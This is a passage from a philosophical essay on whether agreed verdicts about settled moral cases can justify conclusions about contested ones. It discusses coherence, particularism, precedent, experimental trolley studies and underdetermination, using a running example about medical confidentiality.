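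Hurley can accept either reason, since fairness to litigants and avoiding conflicting rules are both values that a theory has to take into account. But then precedent gets its authority from those values, and the judge uses coherence only to work out how they fit with the others. A doctor has no such duty to her predecessors. If doctors have always kept silent about hereditary disease, but the best account of confidentiality favours telling the brother, she can treat their practice as a mistake.

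## The view that people can agree on cases without agreeing on principles

Dworkin and Hurley both assume that when people agree about a case, some principle explains the agreement. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people often agree because they keep their deeper principles out of the discussion. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes settle on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on anything more fundamental. If they disagree about an abstract idea, they turn back to particulars.

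Suppose a hospital committee discusses the case of a patient who intends to kill a woman. One member is a utilitarian, another believes the woman has a right to be warned, and a third thinks a doctor's purpose is to protect life. Without giving up their theories or even mentioning them, all three can agree that the doctor may warn her because her life is in danger and a warning could save it.

Sunstein thought that such agreements make a society more stable and let people with different outlooks show each other respect. Someone who loses a case on a narrow ground hasn't been told that her deepest convictions are wrong. People also reach such agreements outside the courts. They support protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some feel a duty to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal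 Agreement*, a pair of lectures on the same theme, begins with a remark by the utilitarian John Stuart Mill that people who differ in their "ultimate standard" often agree about secondary ends.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked with an American national commission on medical research in the 1970s. In "The Tyranny of Principles" (1981), he reported that its members largely agreed about particular kinds of research but disagreed when they explained why. But the same commission published the Belmont Report, which sets out three general principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Its members could evidently agree on principles too, if they were broad enough.

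Incompletely theorized agreements are a problem for the argument from settled cases to contested ones. When the committee turns to the brother who may have a hereditary disease, the utilitarian will want to tell him if the benefit of early treatment outweighs the harm of losing patients' trust. The believer in rights may say that the brother has no right to facts about his sister's body. They agreed about the threatened woman, but they have no shared theory to apply to the brother. Sunstein would advise them to look for another narrow point of agreement, such as giving the sister time and help to tell him herself. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle what the committee should do if she still refuses.

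### Does an analogy need a principle?

Sunstein thought courts can do much of their work by analogy, comparing a new case with settled ones. Dworkin objected in "In Praise of Theory" (1997) that any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so a judge needs a principle to say which similarities matter.

In one of Dworkin's examples, women were harmed by a drug that several companies had made, and they couldn't prove which company had supplied the pills. The question was whether all the companies should share the cost. The women could compare the companies to other businesses whose products injure people, while the companies could compare themselves to strangers whom a court orders to pay for an accident they had nothing to do with. Dworkin concluded that "analogy without theory is blind", because a judge can't choose between these comparisons without a view about why causing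 an injury makes someone responsible for it.

Dworkin thought judges could decide cases without first working out a whole theory of law. A lawyer can usually rely on a modest principle unchallenged. But if someone points out that her principle conflicts with another part of the law, or has unacceptable results elsewhere, she must defend it with a more general one. Dworkin called this "justificatory ascent", and he thought nobody could know in advance how general her arguments would have to become.

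The point about analogies is sound, and Sunstein accepts most of it, since he allows judges to use low-level principles. The committee's reason for warning the woman is already general, because it would apply to any doctor and any intended victim. The remaining dispute is over whether people need anything more abstract. Dworkin's second point shows that any judgment might need a more general defence, but it doesn't show that every judgment does. People are also more certain that the doctor may warn the woman than they are of any theory of confidentiality. If they can't find a theory to support the warning, they have little reason to change their minds about it.

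In contested cases, however, someone does object, and the utilitarian can't answer the believer in rights by repeating that both would warn the threatened woman. A rule can sometimes spare them the argument, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, judges may agree on a result under a rule while disagreeing about what justifies the rule. If the hospital has no rule about hereditary disease, the committee members have to give each other reasons. Those reasons may not have to be very abstract, but Sunstein's advice to avoid abstraction works best where the disagreement is mild.

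The committee can publish a decision with a single narrow reason, but each member still needs her own reason to vote for it. Sunstein's account of agreement doesn't explain how she can find one.

### Reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism. McNaughton and Rawling's *Contours of the Practical Landscape* describes its original form as roughly the claim that there are no true moral principles that are both short enough to state and possible to know. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy defended the more modest claim that moral thought and judgment do not depend on having a supply of principles.

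His main argument is holism about reasons, the thesis that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The first example below comes from McNaughton and Rawling, and the next two come from Dancy.

| Feature | What it usually does | Where this changes |
|---|---|---|
| It is very cold outside | Counts in favour of wearing a coat | Counts against it if you want to impress your hosts in Moscow |
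| A statement would be a lie | Counts against making it | Does not count against it in a game where lying is part of the fun |
| You borrowed a book from someone | Counts in favour of giving it back to him | Gives no such reason if he stole it from a library |
| A disclosure would tell someone about a danger to his health | Counts in favour of making it | Counts against it if he has chosen not to know |

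The last example applies directly to the brother's case. Principle C, the rule about warnings, was drawn from cases such as the threatened woman and the neighbour above the faulty boiler. But suppose the brother has always told his family he doesn't want to know what diseases he may have inherited. Then the fact that a disclosure would inform him about his own body looks like a reason for the doctor to keep quiet.

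We couldn't have seen this from the settled cases, because hardly anyone would choose not to know about a murderer or a carbon monoxide leak. If holism is true, we can use agreement about settled cases to learn what a feature did in those cases, but we can't be sure it will do the same in a contested one.

### Adding the conditions

An obvious reply is to put the exception into the principle, so that Principle C allows a warning unless the person has chosen not to know. Holism doesn't rule out such principles, and theorists who, like Hurley, look for the circumstances in which one reason gives way to another can also look for those in which a reason disappears or reverses.

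Particularists answer that nobody could finish the list. The brother's wish not to know may count for less if he has young children who could have inherited the disease, and for more if he has been close to suicide. We could write "unless his wish is reasonable", but then we would need moral judgment to apply the principle. McNaughton and Rawling mention that particularists can fall back on the claim that nobody can specify the conditions without using moral terms.

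Adding conditions also makes the theory more complicated, and each one brings it closer to the separate rule for every case that Rawls wanted to avoid. Some conditions are worth the added complexity. The one about choosing not to know can be explained by the fact that a warning is for the benefit of the person warned, so he can usually decline it. The same explanation covers a patient who asks not to hear her own prognosis. A condition added only to get one verdict right will not help with any other case.

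McNaughton and Rawling accept that many reasons count for acts in some cases and against them in others, but they think some, which they call "universal reasons", always count in the same direction. Their main example is undeserved harm, which they think always counts against an act that would cause it. Suppose a man threatens to harm several innocent people unless you harm one. Harming that one person is a means of preventing more harm, so the fact that your act would harm someone counts in its favour. But it still counts against the act too. So a particularist who finds a case where a feature counts in favour of an act hasn't shown that the feature no longer counts against it.

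This is a useful correction, but universal reasons give less guidance than they seem to. "Breaking faith with a patient always counts against an act" is very likely true, and McNaughton and Rawling admit that its truth is partly built into the idea of fidelity. Before the doctor can apply the principle, she has to decide whether telling the brother would break faith with his sister or whether his sister was never entitled to that much secrecy, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

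They also concede to Dancy that moral thinking doesn't require universal reasons. They simply think that such reasons exist.

Dancy conceded that holism seems to put causing someone pain on the same level as setting out with the left foot first, since either might matter in some circumstances. So he proposed "default reasons", which count unless something prevents them. We need a special explanation only when a default reason fails to count.

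Default reasons preserve much of the argument from settled cases. If warning someone of danger is a default reason, we can presume that it counts in the brother's case, and anyone who disagrees must explain why it doesn't. His wish not to know would be a good answer, but his living in another city would not. The argument then supports only a presumption, but Rawls's version didn't support much more, since it let a contested case count against a principle.

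Dancy still has to explain how we know which reasons are defaults. He relied on the skill of a competent judge, which he compared to knowing what a word means. Speakers can use a familiar word correctly in a new sentence without following a rule they could state. But they also agree about nearly all new sentences, while competent people disagree about the brother. Dancy's appeal to skill therefore does little to help when two skilled judges reach opposite verdicts.

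### Coherence or the better answer

Joseph Raz's doubts about coherence would remain even if every reason always counted in the same direction. In *The Relevance of Coherence*, Raz (1992) suspected that coherence theories of morality and law owed much of their popularity to Rawls, with Dworkin contributing in law. He thought coherence was sometimes desirable, but he wanted its supporters to show why it should ever prevail over the morally best decision.

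Suppose the law leaves a judge some choice, and she picks the morally better decision over one more in keeping with the spirit of existing law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barbara Levenbook held in "The Role of Coherence in Legal Reasoning" (1984) that this judge has made a legal mistake. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick had required only that a decision cohere to a minimal degree with some part of the law. Beyond that, he thought good consequences could outweigh any further gain in coherence. Levenbook thought this neglected judges' responsibility, which legislatures do not share, to be faithful to existing law.

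Her argument works for courts, but a doctor has no such duty to common opinion. The doctor can still use coherence as evidence. If her verdict clashes with many others that she is sure of, she may well have misjudged the case and should look at it again. But once she has checked the verdict carefully, she may keep it even if the clash remains.

Levenbook and Raz agreed that judges should seek coherence within one area of law, not across the whole system. Different areas can have different principles, so the decision that fits best with one area might make the law as a whole less coherent. Levenbook thought a theory that rejected such a decision for that reason must be wrong.

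Professional secrets show why this view is attractive. A doctor may warn a woman that a patient plans to kill her, but a Catholic priest who learns of the same plan in confession may not, under his church's rules. If coherence had to extend to all secrets, we would need either one principle that allows both practices or a reason to treat one as a mistake. On Levenbook's view, medicine can have its own principle.

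Dworkin partly agreed. Under his rule of "local priority", if a principle fits badly with the area of law a case belongs to, this counts heavily against using it there, however well it fits elsewhere. But he also let judges give a boundary between areas less weight, or even abolish it, if the people subject to the law no longer see it as marking an important difference.

Dworkin was right not to take the boundaries between areas for granted. A doctor who says that medicine and the confessional are separate areas has to explain what makes them different, perhaps that confession is a religious rite while medical secrecy exists to help people get treatment. In doing so, she compares the two areas. It is reasonable to stop at local coherence when nobody questions the boundary, but we can't use it to decide where the boundary should be.

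### Consistency without a system

In *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World* (2015), the philosopher Patricia Marino argues that people don't need a unified system of principles, even within one area. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that the demand to unify our principles makes sense only if we don't value several distinct things. She thinks we do value several distinct things, so we shouldn't regard conflicts between our principles as faults to remove.

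Marino asks instead for "case consistency", which means that a person should not judge two cases differently unless she can point to a difference between them that she is willing to "stand behind" as morally relevant. If a trusting relative asks about something you have promised to keep secret, you can put the promise first in that case and honesty first in another without ranking the two in general.

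Case consistency requires a doctor who would warn the neighbour above the faulty boiler, but not the brother, to name a relevant difference between the two cases. If she says that the brother's danger comes from his own body, she should be ready to stay silent about similar dangers in other cases. If she isn't, she has some reason to tell the brother. Case consistency can therefore take someone from a settled case to a contested one. It does this through small principles, because a difference she relies on in one case has to matter in others too, unless she can explain why it doesn't. Marino is really arguing against the demand to organise these principles into a system.

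The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that case consistency is strict enough. Someone who thinks that a lie told on Tuesday is worse than one told on Wednesday, and applies this every week, is perfectly consistent, and so is a committed racist who never wavers. Marino considers this objection in the book and gives three answers:

- Every method that starts from people's convictions must assume something about which differences matter.
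- A systematic theory is worse off, because it has to rely on a single standard.
- People have to argue for the differences they rely on, so a view like the one about Tuesdays will rarely come up.

The reviewer replies that a system at least gives us something to appeal to, since a belief about Tuesdays would clash with the rest of what the person thinks. This reply works well against odd, isolated beliefs but less well against the racist, whose convictions may thoroughly support each other. Critics usually do better by attacking the false factual claims racists rely on, and Marino can do that as easily as anyone.

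Marino's view is more persuasive as an explanation of why some disputes last. The reviewer finds it an attractive way to understand a disagreement about lying to protect a friend, where two people may weigh honesty and loyalty differently without either reasoning badly. Perhaps the brother's case is similar, and two conscientious doctors could reach opposite verdicts without a mistake in reasoning. But their hospital may still need a single policy, and her account gives no method for choosing one.

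### Working out what we have not been told

If moral truths do not form a system, it is harder to use the ones we know to discover others. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz applies this point to large language models, AI systems trained on huge quantities of text. Queloz starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that the world contains "some relatively simple web of truth" into which lies do not fit. If so, a model could fill gaps and correct errors in its training data by working out what fits with everything else.

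If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, so a model that has learned only the first fact can infer the second. A detective can expose several lying witnesses by similar reasoning, because even a well-rehearsed story will probably contradict something he has established independently.

Queloz argues that values may offer no such help. He draws on pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that there are many distinct values, which conflict and cannot all be measured in a common unit. At least one of two conflicting beliefs about geography must be false, but the doctor can believe that honesty favours telling the brother and that loyalty to the patient favours silence without either belief being false. She may reasonably regret whatever she gives up. A model that removed the conflict as an error would misrepresent the values it was supposed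 to learn.

Some researchers have built models that represent such conflicts. One, Kaleido, lists values that bear on a described situation and estimates whether each supports or opposes the act. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it might list honesty and the friend's well-being. Queloz thinks this can usefully remind people of things they have overlooked. But Kaleido's relevance scores reflect how likely another model, GPT-4, was to mention a value in that situation, not how much the value matters there. Queloz also thinks that even a model like Kaleido depends entirely on its data to be comprehensive.

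That last claim is too strong. Pluralists don't have to treat the verdicts about the neighbour above the boiler and the brother as unconnected, even though the first doesn't entail the second in the way that "east" entails "west". Marino would ask for a relevant difference between the cases, and Dancy would presume that a default reason counts in both. The first verdict therefore gives some support to the second, and methods that train AI systems on example judgments need only this weaker support. Conflicts of value don't make moral truth inconsistent either. "Honesty counts in favour of telling him" and "loyalty counts against it" can both be true, since each states only a pro tanto reason.

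Queloz also thinks that the less systematic values are, the more of our practical decisions we must make ourselves. Even if a model reliably predicted which considerations people find relevant, the person acting would still have to judge what is most important to her. This is convincing for someone deciding whether to give up a safe job to become a musician, but less so for the doctor, because patients need to know what will happen to their secrets whichever doctor they see. The doctor has to make the decision herself, but she can be mistaken about what matters most, and a colleague or a model might give her good reason to think she is.

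## The view that shared judgments have no authority of their own

Sunstein, Dancy and Marino disagree about how far a settled verdict can guide us, but all let the doctor start from one. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer doubted that she should. In "Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium" (1974), he asked why anyone assumes that our verdicts on particular cases are mostly sound. They could equally come from religions we no longer believe, strange ideas about sex and the body, or customs that once helped a group survive. If they do, he thought, we should forget them and start again from moral axioms as close to self-evident as we can get.

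Singer also complained that Rawls's method makes the validity of a moral theory depend on who uses it. Two societies with different considered judgments could each reach an equilibrium, and each would have a valid theory, even if one theory condemned what the other required.

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, put the objection more generally in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He argued that making a set of beliefs coherent gives us more reason to accept them only if some of them were credible to begin with, and that believing something doesn't make it credible. Observations have some credibility because the things we observe normally cause them. Brandt found no comparable reason to trust moral convictions, so he thought fitting them to principles only rearranged our prejudices.

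A conviction is not obviously more credible when many people share it. If ten people have read the same false newspaper story, they will agree about what happened, and we learn no more by asking all ten than by asking one. People who grew up in the same culture may agree about promises for a similar reason.

### When nearly everyone accepted slavery

In a hypothetical eighteenth-century port where people own slaves, the townspeople agree that a man who finds a neighbour's runaway slave should return him, and that a dealer who lies about a slave's age owes the buyer money. The principle that one person can own another accounts for both verdicts. A ship's captain then discovers a runaway slave stowed away on board, and people disagree about whether he must turn back. The three-step argument implies that the captain should return the slave to his owner.

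Rawls's 1951 conditions would exclude many of the verdicts that approved of slavery, because the judges must not stand to gain and must consider everyone's interests as if they were their own. The agreement was also narrower than it looked, since it left out the slaves' own judgments. But some people who owned no slaves and made no money from slavery still approved of it, and calm reflection didn't always change their minds.

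Wide reflective equilibrium also tests moral judgments against background theories. Defenders of slavery often relied on false claims about natural inferiority. But in the port, the available theories of human nature came from the same society as the verdicts, so a conscientious person could have consulted those theories and felt reassured about the verdicts.

The history of abolition is more encouraging for the method. Britons had long been outraged when North African pirates enslaved British sailors, and churches collected money to ransom them. Abolitionists could ask what made an African captive different. In 1787 Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling slave with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The question worked as an argument because the people who saw it already had firm judgments about how to treat a man and a brother. Singer could say that a principle of equality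 persuaded people, and surely it did in part, but they were readier to accept the principle because they already applied it to one another.

### Where initial credibility might come from

Knight replies that considered judgments are credible enough to start from, and that comparing them with background theories and other people's beliefs removes bias. The example of the port shows how much this depends on which other people we consult. Baumberger and Brun concede more to Brandt by including his demand in their account of reflective equilibrium. They require that enough of the commitments a person ends up with have some credibility apart from their coherence. They thus accept his point about logic but leave open whether moral convictions can meet the requirement.

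Fanselow argues that when two beliefs conflict, we should keep the one that contributes more to the coherence of everything we believe, and that the intuitions that survive are credible because of that contribution. This is useful advice about what to revise, but it doesn't answer Brandt's objection, because a belief can contribute to coherence without being credible. The belief that people could be property, for example, contributed a great deal to the coherence of a slave owner's views on debt, theft and inheritance.

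*Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* gives a more modest answer. It grants Brandt that the method can't guarantee a true theory, but defends it as the only method that leads to rational belief. Whether that is true depends on what the critics would use instead.

Singer would use axioms, such as the claim that one person's good matters no more than another's. That claim is also a moral conviction, so he has to explain why seeming self-evident is better evidence than seeming right in a case. His partial answer is that evolution is unlikely to have favoured equal concern for strangers, so we can't dismiss that axiom as a product of evolution. But many people have found it self-evident that some are born to rule, and abstract convictions like that have done at least as much harm as mistaken judgments about cases.

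Singer's own best-known argument, from 1972, starts from the principle that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He applied it to a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom you ought to save even though wading in will ruin your clothes, and argued that it also requires people in rich countries to give much more to relieve famine. He could say that the pond only illustrates the principle, but the case also helps his argument, since few of his readers would have accepted a principle that required them to leave the child in the pond.

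Brandt tried to justify a moral code without relying on any moral convictions. He asked which desires a person would keep after repeatedly and vividly confronting all the relevant facts, and then which moral code someone with only those desires would want for her society. This process removes a lot of prejudice. But if someone still had a cruel desire afterward, Brandt would have to accept the code that person wanted, and most of us would rather reject his method.

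Ronzoni and Valentini conclude that nobody can do moral philosophy without any intuitions. They propose to control how intuitions are used by combining reflective equilibrium with a requirement that principles be justifiable to other people. This would have helped in the port, because nobody could have justified the principle of ownership to the stowaway. But the requirement is itself moral, so Singer could ask where it comes from.

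Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave a sharper example of Brandt's worry in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). Suppose someone is sure, after calm reflection, that we are sometimes morally required to kill people at random. He applies the method faultlessly and still believes this. We wouldn't think him reasonable. A defender of the method can insist that the starting judgments be reasonable and not just considered, but then most of the interesting work is explaining what makes them reasonable, which reflective equilibrium doesn't do.

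This view seems right, so an argument from settled cases needs more than nearly everyone accepting the verdict. It also needs some reason to think that the agreement would survive if people knew more, or that people with different upbringings, including those who lose by the verdict, reached it separately. The verdict that a doctor may warn a woman whom a patient has threatened probably meets this standard, since even the patient would want a warning if someone were planning to kill him.

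### How a mistaken precedent spreads

In law, later judges can't simply discard a bad decision. In "Against Legal Principles" (1995), Larry Alexander and Ken Kress attacked Dworkin's use of precedent. They argued that because courts make mistakes, a principle that fits their decisions will fit the mistakes too. A judge who applies that principle to a new case may repeat an injustice that no rule obliged her to repeat.

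Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings*, compared her to a zoologist who takes over a colleague's unfinished list. The colleague has put whales and porpoises with the fish, and bats and elephants with the mammals. If the new zoologist must treat the list as correct, he has no sensible way to classify a seal. It resembles a porpoise in some ways and a bat in others, and the true principle for deciding which resemblances matter conflicts with the list.

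The comparison is unfair to Dworkin in one respect, because Hercules has a theory of mistakes. He can reject a past decision as wrong, and so take the whale off the list. An example shows how much that helps. Suppose a country's courts have decided whether a doctor may disclose a patient's tuberculosis to people who live with him. They let doctors warn a wife, a brother and a lodger, but not a live-in maid, because the judge thought a man's health was no business of his servants. A doctor now wants to warn a live-in carer.

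One principle allows a doctor to warn anyone at risk who shares the patient's home. Another makes an exception for the patient's employees. The table compares this record with a second one, in which the courts have made the same mistake more often.

| | Wife, brother and lodger: yes. Maid: no | Wife: yes. Maid, cook, governess and gardener: no |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone at risk in the home" | Fits 3 of 4 | Fits 1 of 5 |
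| "Anyone at risk except employees" | Fits 4 of 4 | Fits 5 of 5 |
| Hercules's likely choice | The broad principle, with the maid's case as a mistake | The principle with the exception |
| May the doctor warn the carer? | Yes | No |

The theory of mistakes works for the first record but fails for the second, where the prejudice is more common and so does more damage. Dworkin did allow a judge to accept a poorer fit with past decisions for the sake of a much more just principle. But if she may ignore four decisions out of five, it is hard to see what the decisions add to her own moral judgment.

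Alexander and Kress also argued that legal principles are unnecessary. They claimed that the best principle that fits a record containing mistakes is the correct moral principle with an exception for each past mistake. In the second record, that would be "anyone at risk in the home, except that maid, that cook, that governess and that gardener". This principle fits every decision and still allows the doctor to warn the carer. Dworkin would object that it gives no reason for the exceptions. But there is no good reason for them, and looking for one leads us to repeat the mistake with the carer.

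Dworkin's best answer is that fairness requires courts to treat people alike. Alexander replies that executing one innocent person gives us no reason to execute another. When a record contains both good and bad decisions, equality can also support opposite outcomes, since the carer can ask for the treatment the lodger received. This reply is strong where the earlier decision was plainly wrong, but weaker where judges don't know whether it was.

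Alexander criticizes the way courts reason, but he allows that reflective equilibrium may be the best method in ethics. In ethics, a person starts from her own judgments and can revise them. Precedents are other people's judgments, they stay fixed, and a later judge knows only the facts that an earlier judge thought worth recording. Someone who argues from shared moral verdicts is in an intermediate position, because she relies on other people's judgments but doesn't have to keep them all.

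### Perry's two models

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry thought that Alexander and Kress had attacked only one model of legal principles, which he calls the rationalization model in *Two Models of Legal Principles* (1997). On this model, earlier decisions lay down rules, and the judge looks for the principles that would best justify those rules if the rules were right. On Perry's alternative, the primacy model, the judge looks at the principles that earlier judges relied on. She presumes that those principles are correct, but may modify or reject them if she is confident enough that the earlier judges were wrong.

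Perry suggests that she needs more confidence when the precedent is old and has survived many challenges, when it comes from a higher court, and in areas such as contract, where people plan around the rules. She needs less when the change to the law is small or the existing rule seems very unjust.

He illustrates the models with two judges. Jasper orders a pregnant woman into treatment for drug addiction because the drugs could cause severe brain damage to her child. He doesn't think a fetus is a person, but he thinks the community has an interest in protecting potential human life. Julia then hears a case in which the only danger is a remote chance of some hearing loss. She doubts Jasper's reasoning but can't overrule him.

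On the rationalization model, Julia may choose her own justification for Jasper's rule. She is inclined to doubt that a fetus is a person, but she finds that claim more plausible than the other possible justifications, so it becomes a legal principle. On the primacy model, she starts from Jasper's principle about potential life and keeps it unless she thinks he was clearly wrong. Either way, she decides that the woman's freedom outweighs such a small risk. But on the rationalization model, a claim that both judges doubted has entered the law, and it may affect cases that neither imagined. If Julia later sits on a court that can overrule Jasper, the primacy model allows her to do so when she is confident that he was clearly wrong, unless someone's reasonable reliance on his ruling matters more.

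The primacy model also handles the carer's case better. No matter how many servants' claims the courts have rejected, a judge today can be very confident that a maid's lungs matter as much as a lodger's. The judge may have to leave it to a higher court to overrule those decisions, but she needn't extend their reasoning to the carer.

Perry mainly replies that Alexander and Kress wrote as if a judge could choose between correct and incorrect principles, when in a hard case the judge doesn't know which are correct. An earlier court's principle may be right even though the judge doubts it, and abandoning it will certainly mean treating people inconsistently. Alexander and Kress had suggested that the judge could simply take account of people's expectations. Perry answers that those expectations deserve protection only if the courts have already undertaken to follow precedent, so following precedent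 needs a separate justification.

He also suggests a way to repair the rationalization model. If a rule has no morally plausible justification, the judge can leave it out of the settled law that her principles have to fit. Hercules would then drop all four decisions about servants from the second record before he began counting. This resembles Rawls's restriction to considered judgments and has the same limit, because a judge who shared the old contempt for servants would find the rule plausible.

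In *For Legal Principles*, Berman (2017) defends another kind of principle, which exists because of social facts and helps determine what the legal rules are. He argues that Alexander and Kress's criticism doesn't apply to these principles, even if it succeeds against Dworkin's. But these principles don't morally justify the rules, so they can't supply what Dworkin wanted.

Perry's presumption rests partly on the value of predictable courts, which has no close equivalent when we ask what is right. Outside the law, a shared judgment deserves a presumption in its favor only to the extent that the people who share it are likely to be right.

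### Verdicts that depend on what came before

Psychologists have tested people's judgments about the two cases that Hurka used against Dworkin. In the first, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one man. In the second, someone saves them by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In a 2007 study, Marc Hauser and colleagues put both cases to 2,646 people. According to *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), 89 per cent thought diverting the trolley was permissible and 11 per cent thought pushing the man was. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known experiments, also found this difference among 6,842 people, and *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) lists it among the findings that replicated.

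Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) asked whether such verdicts depend on the order in which people see the cases. They presented cases about side effects, omissions and moral luck to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and nearly 1,400 people outside universities. People who first read about pushing the man were more likely to judge the two trolley cases alike. The order influenced philosophers as easily as it did everyone else.

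Afterwards the participants said whether they accepted some related general principles, and the order of the cases also affected the philosophers' answers to these questions. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium because principles can't do much to correct an unreliable verdict if the order of the cases has influenced both. Two philosophers could follow the method carefully and reach different theories because they happened to start with different examples.

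In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman had people wait and think about other versions of the case before answering, but this didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers' judgments were also no more stable if they knew the trolley problem well, claimed expertise on it, or said they already had a settled opinion. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) later tested ethicists for five kinds of bias. The ethicists showed some of the biases but did slightly better than other people in some cases.

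These experiments mostly used puzzles, which philosophers discuss because they are difficult. It would be much more surprising if reading about a trolley changed someone's mind about punishing a man for a crime he didn't commit. Jennifer Wright (2010) did find that people's verdicts on clear cases were stable, and that their confidence predicted fairly well which verdicts would change, though her best-known examples were about knowledge, not ethics.

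*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) also provides a little evidence from everyday rules. Participants judged 25 scenarios, some about waiting in line. One group answered questions about how the act would affect people before giving a verdict, and the other gave the verdict first. The two groups' verdicts didn't differ significantly in any scenario. The study didn't vary the order of the scenarios, so it doesn't contradict Schwitzgebel and Cushman. It suggests that asking people to think about consequences may not change a verdict that considering another case would change.

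### What people share across countries

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) collected trolley verdicts from 70,000 people in 42 countries. They added a case in which the diverted trolley would loop back and hit the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. In every country, people found it most acceptable to divert the trolley (81 per cent on average across countries), less acceptable to divert it onto the loop (72 per cent), and least acceptable to push the man (51 per cent).

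The ranking is about as settled as any moral finding could be, but the verdict on pushing is not. Far more of these participants accepted pushing than did those in Hauser's study, so one sample is not enough to call a case settled. A principle that makes pushing harder to justify than diverting fits the answers from all 42 countries, but forbidding pushing altogether conflicts with the answers of about half the participants.

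A shared ranking can also have a poor explanation. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) cites Awad and colleagues for the explanation that pushing involves personal force, which means the agent uses his own muscles on the victim. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2009 that about twice as many people approved of dropping the man through a trapdoor with a switch as approved of pushing him. Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries and found an effect of personal force in every group of countries.

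In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer argued that we recoil from pushing someone to their death because our ancestors lived in small groups, where violence was always at close range. He saw no moral importance in whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), he concluded more generally that once we understand the mental shortcuts behind our intuitions, the fact that utilitarianism conflicts with those intuitions is no longer a good objection to it.

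Singer is right that it makes no moral difference whether the agent uses her muscles to kill. Someone who learns that she objects to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, but not to dropping him through a trapdoor, should trust her reaction less. But many people object to the trapdoor as well, and Bago and colleagues found that, in Western countries at least, personal force mattered most when the agent was using the victim as a means. A principle against using people could therefore survive even if we discount the part of the reaction that depends on touching them. The experiments show which features people respond to, but we need a moral judgment to decide which of them should matter, and Singer makes one when he dismisses the use of muscles.

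In the Moral Machine, an online game, players chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The countries fell into three broad groups. The preference for the young was much weaker in the group that included many East Asian countries. Players in the group that included much of Latin America showed a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women over men.

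Players also tended to save people of higher social status, such as an executive over a homeless person. Hardly anyone would defend that as a principle, and Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out choosing victims by age, sex or physical condition in 2017. A defender of considered judgments can fairly object to this evidence, because the players were mostly young men making quick choices in a game that gave them no way to treat two people equally. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added that option, most people chose it in cases where the potential victims differed in traits such as age, sex and status.

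People within a country also differ about which considerations are relevant. Jesse Graham and colleagues found in 2009 that people on the political left gave priority to harm and fairness, while those on the right put more emphasis on loyalty, authority and purity. Many Labs 2 confirmed this. Two neighbours may therefore agree that a soldier shouldn't desert his friends, one because they would suffer and the other because desertion is disloyal.

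About half of the people in the 42-country study would not push one person to save five, even though the preference for saving more lives looks like the best candidate for a principle that nearly everyone shares.

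## Whether settled cases point to a single principle

Even if everyone agreed about the settled cases and judged them correctly, more than one principle could fit their verdicts. Principles A and B both do, for example, but only A lets the doctor tell the brother. Philosophers call this underdetermination. When it occurs, the settled cases don't decide the contested one, and anyone who claims they do must have chosen between the principles on some other ground.

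### Green emeralds and grue ones

Goodman showed how bad the problem can get in the chapter where he also defended the circle of rules and inferences. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald dug up after the date.

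A moral version is easy to construct. "Doctors should follow Principle A until the end of 2040 and keep every secret after that" fits every verdict that Principle A fits today. So does "Doctors should follow Principle A, except towards brothers". We can vary the date or the exception without limit, so infinitely many principles fit any finite set of verdicts.

The first of these looks needlessly complicated because it mentions a date, but Goodman answered that this depends on the language we start from. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", with blue and green swapped. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word that mentions a date.

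Goodman's solution was to generalise with "entrenched" words, which people have often used in generalisations that they then applied to new cases. This rules out "grue", but it is a risky rule for ethics. In the imaginary country whose courts let doctors warn a lodger, but not a maid, about tuberculosis, "servant" would have been thoroughly entrenched. New observations can also expose a bad generalisation in science, whereas people may keep a bad moral generalisation just because they continue to agree with one another.

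### Two missed verdicts

Principles A and B tie because both fit perfectly. Often the choice is between a simple principle that misses a few verdicts and a complicated one that misses none. Beckstead (2013) compares this to drawing a curve through measurements. A wiggly enough curve can pass through every point, but it will usually predict new points worse than a straight line that misses some, because the wiggles follow the errors in the measurements. Beckstead argues that moral judgments, like measurements, are data, and that we should expect some of them to be wrong.

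Suppose a simple principle matches 18 of 20 settled verdicts and a complex one matches all 20. If each verdict has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, we can calculate how likely these verdicts would be if each principle were true:

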